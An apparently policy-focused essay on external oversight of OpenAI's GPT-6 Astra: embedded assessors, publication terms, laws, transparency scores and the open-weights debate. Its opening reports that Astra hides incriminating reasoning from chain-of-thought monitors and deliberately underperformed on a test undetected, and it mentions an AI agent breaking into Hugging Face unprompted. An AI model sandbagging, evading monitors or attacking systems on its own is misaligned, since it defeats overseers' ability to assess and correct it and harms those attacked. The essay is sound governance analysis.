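OpenAI also published a finding that weakens its own case. Its monitors rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, and OpenAI reported that Astra is better than Sol at controlling that text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but the finding makes Astra's perfect record with the tempting targets less reassuring, because a model that can hide its reasoning may also behave well only when it suspects a test.

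Even unlimited time with the finished model would leave a good deal unchecked. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons:

- some of the worst failures may happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release;
- many risks depend on the company's controls and habits as much as on the model;
- models may notice that someone is evaluating them.

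The Hugging Face break-in is an example of the first. It happened early in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that companies would be the first to use the most advanced systems, and that this internal use would be a main source of risk.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outsiders had examined OpenAI's models before, on terms that gave the company a lot of control. When METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let it read the raw chain of thought and use a version of the model with some restrictions removed. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

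The Hugging Face break-in increased the pressure for better checks. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles OpenAI published ten days later. Outsiders would test its safeguards and review its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is under control. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

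On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models | A model's internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |
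| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Sets its own priorities within the access agreed |
| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Assessors get much more access than customers do. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. METR can sample the records of a training run and look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed.

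However, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that colleagues help outsiders find their blind spots. If employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

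OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says both sides intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, so Altman may still keep his promise. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had entered into it voluntarily and the partners were credible, but he still saw it as a retreat. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments to the White House and did not mention Altman's promise.

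### What the assessors may publish

Apollo's publication rules are better than those METR worked under in June. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can report any refusal to confirm.

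Transluce has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI can ask for redactions. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI declined. But it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction covers the period that worries Apollo, when a company is already using a powerful model that the public has not heard of. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

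The committee's independence is open to question. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that grades the company on its agreement with California's attorney general, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board.

A rough calculation shows why the right to publish matters as much as access. Suppose readers think there is a probability *p* that a model has a serious hidden fault. If the fault exists, assessors find it with probability *d*, and readers then hear about it with probability *r*. Assuming the assessors never raise a false alarm, the probability of a fault after a reassuring report is

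*p*(1 − *dr*) / (1 − *pdr*).

The figures below are invented, and *p* is 20% throughout.

| Assessment | *d* | *r* | Probability of a fault after a reassuring report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days, free to publish | 10% | 100% | 18% |
| Several months, half of bad findings reach the public | 60% | 50% | 15% |
| Several months, free to publish | 60% | 100% | 9% |

Three days of testing barely changes a reasonable reader's mind, and Apollo took a similar view of its own results. Several months of access help much more, but a company that can block half of the bad news loses more than half of the benefit. The right to announce that OpenAI withheld something raises *r*, because readers know to be suspicious even without the details.

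### Money, jobs and dismissals

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and desks. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which presumably delay staff moving between an assessor and the company.

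Goodfire's position is more awkward. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but a company that could sell itself to OpenAI later has more at stake than a non-profit does.

The assessors also depend on OpenAI's staff being willing to talk. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and were not the source of a leak to The Information. They said that former colleagues were now afraid to work with outside experts as they used to. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers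 dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reported their warning of a "chilling" effect.

The letter gives one side of a dispute, and its writers have an interest in how people see their dismissal. But they know this kind of work well. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo. If people in such jobs become cautious, assessors will learn less, whatever their agreements allow.

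### What the law requires

A year before Astra, almost nothing in American law required OpenAI to tell outsiders about a new model's dangers. Three states have since passed laws, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models have taken effect.

| Rule | Starts | What the largest developers must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | The law requires no audit |
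| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | The law requires no audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties to California's and New York's | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Keep technical documents, summarise the training data, test for serious risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission can evaluate a model itself |
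| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December | An auditor whom the company hires |

The American state laws mainly require companies to describe what they do. In California, a developer must report how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but it does not have to use any. It may also remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes if it explains why.

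California's law is nonetheless stronger than anything Musk could rely on, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework or for making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's promises in such a framework are therefore enforceable, unlike its founders' promise of openness. But the fine is small for a company of OpenAI's size, and a developer that writes a vague framework has little risk of being fined for breaking it.

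Illinois went further and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Auditors will see things that readers of a published framework can't, but no audits will take place under this law before 2028.

Only the European Union gives a public authority a right to access the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It needs a reason, such as a suspected breach or a serious risk, and it cannot share the model with researchers generally. The duty to test for serious risks applies to models above a capability threshold. The law presumes a model is above that threshold if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

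Below that level, the AI Act places fewer duties on developers of open models. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and a description of its architecture, need not prepare the technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still respect copyright law and summarise its training data. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models, so OpenAI could not avoid the testing duties by publishing Astra.

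Congress has considered going further than the states. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* described the Frontier Act, a bill introduced in the same month as the Hugging Face disclosure. Larger developers would have to publish a quarterly assessment of the risks from their internal models and pay for a yearly compliance audit. The very largest would also have to retain an independent verifier. The quarterly assessments would cover some of what OpenAI's agreement stops Transluce from publishing.

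The Trump administration chose voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to put safety teams and auditors in place by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to hire auditors before anyone has settled what they should check.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's dismissals had just shown the danger of leaving companies in charge. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so tends to see companies at their worst, but a company that breaks the accord risks only embarrassment. However, the accord took effect within weeks, while Illinois's audits are more than a year away.

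### How much the companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic comparison of what companies tell the public. The most recent edition, which Wan and colleagues published in December 2025, has 100 yes-or-no indicators about how a company built a model, what the model can do, and how people use it. Companies can submit a report on themselves, and when one declines, the researchers assemble the answers from public documents. The researchers award a point for each indicator a company satisfies.

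The indicators in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* are specific. One gives a point for naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how website owners can block it. OpenAI names GPTBot and publishes instructions for blocking it.

| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
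| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |

The average score was 41. Mistral and the other best-known makers of open-weight models scored below OpenAI. IBM's score shows that a commercial company can answer almost every question, although IBM was not competing to build the most powerful model.

The Index measures whether a company has published an answer, not whether the answer is true. The assessors inside OpenAI should be able to help check that. The Index also predates Astra, and it gives a company no extra points for publishing an embarrassing result such as Astra's reduced monitorability.

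### Why OpenAI might be right to keep Astra closed

OpenAI released gpt-oss after finding that even a copy trained to do harm stayed below the "High" level. GPT-6 Astra is above that level without any such training, so by the same test OpenAI could not publish Astra's weights.

The safeguards work only because OpenAI runs the model. Its monitors check Astra's use of software tools and can stop an agent that seems to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI says this takes a lot of computing power. Someone with a downloaded copy could leave the monitors out. If a researcher discovers a new jailbreak, OpenAI can fix it for every user at once. It could also withdraw Astra altogether, which Meta could not do with the first LLaMA.

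Keeping a model closed also lets a company give defenders a head start. OpenAI opened Astra's advanced hacking features to selected testers before expanding access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a specialised model for finding and repairing flaws. Security teams have to apply for access to it. If the model had been free to download, criminals could have had it on the same day as the people repairing the software.

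### What closure costs

The same arrangement lets OpenAI decide who counts as a defender. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because of restrictions like these. Zuckerberg's warning about concentrated power also applies, even if he has his own reasons for giving it. A few companies now control both the tools that can break into well-protected systems and the rules for using them.

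Researchers also lose the ability to choose their own questions. With the weights, they could retest Astra whenever they thought of a better method, study why its chain of thought became less informative, and publish without asking permission. They could still do so in ten years. When OpenAI retired the GPT-3 models, outside researchers could no longer rerun studies that had used them through its servers.

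Keeping Astra closed prevents less harm the sooner open models catch up, and by July Moonshot was already close. If open models match Astra's hacking ability within a year, keeping it closed only delays the danger. That delay could still be very valuable if software makers use it to repair flaws, but OpenAI can't make them do so.

### Washington and open weights

In the summer of 2026, two events gave people in Washington reason to think about restrictions. The release of Kimi K3 suggested that Chinese companies would soon be giving away models as good as America's best, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that an AI agent could attack a real company without being asked to. Some commentators feared that open weights would be misused, and people such as OpenAI's Dean Ball feared that free models would deter investment.

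Their opponents were better organised, and 235 companies signed the open letter that Microsoft arranged in July. Many of these companies build products on open models, so they had commercial reasons to sign. Zuckerberg took the same side in August.

Opponents of restrictions on publishing model weights seem to have won, as no general limit appears to have followed. The September accord concerns safety teams, auditors and controls inside companies. Two weeks after the signing, Meta released Muse Spark Open, then the strongest American open-weight model. The Frontier Act, as Transformer described it, would regulate developers through disclosure and audits. But a company that published a model as capable as Astra would still be unable to recall it.

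### Whether access can replace release

People who ask for open weights and people who ask for embedded assessors often both want assurance that a company's statements about its model are true, but the two arrangements let them check different statements. With open weights, anyone can test what the finished model can do. The weights contain no record of how the model behaved during training, how the company used it internally, or whether the company's monitors noticed when something went wrong. Studying a downloaded copy of Astra would not have revealed the Hugging Face break-in.

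Access can give better evidence than open release for claims about OpenAI's conduct. For claims about the model, new methods may narrow the gap between the two. When outsiders test a closed model, the company usually sees the test questions and could train on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a benchmark for confidential biosecurity tests in which the cryptographic computation took just over a minute. It also describes a test arrangement in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A company can still prepare for the topics on such a test, but it can't memorise the answers.

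MINT Research also describes the framework of AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage started in January 2026. The framework has four levels of assurance, from short audits that largely take the company's documents on trust to continuous checks designed to withstand deliberate deception. OpenAI's pilots look closer to the lower end. They last weeks or months, OpenAI approves the staff in at least one of them, and it decides on requests for more access.

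Outside assessors can still publish things that a company would prefer to keep quiet. NPR reported that METR's recent account of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development had alarmed people in the field and prompted calls for regulation. Anthropic had let METR in and bore the consequences. OpenAI has so far only signed agreements, which a company planning to suppress every serious finding could also have signed. The agreements will be better evidence of OpenAI's integrity if an assessor reports something damaging and OpenAI neither buries the evidence nor ends the arrangement. Apollo's four months run into the spring of 2027.

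Even a successful programme would leave out most of the people who could use open weights. OpenAI chose the four organisations that have access to its systems, and they will study questions they agreed with the company. Connor Leahy needed nobody's approval when he tried to rebuild GPT-2 as an undergraduate. A student today could read Apollo's reports but couldn't repeat its experiments.
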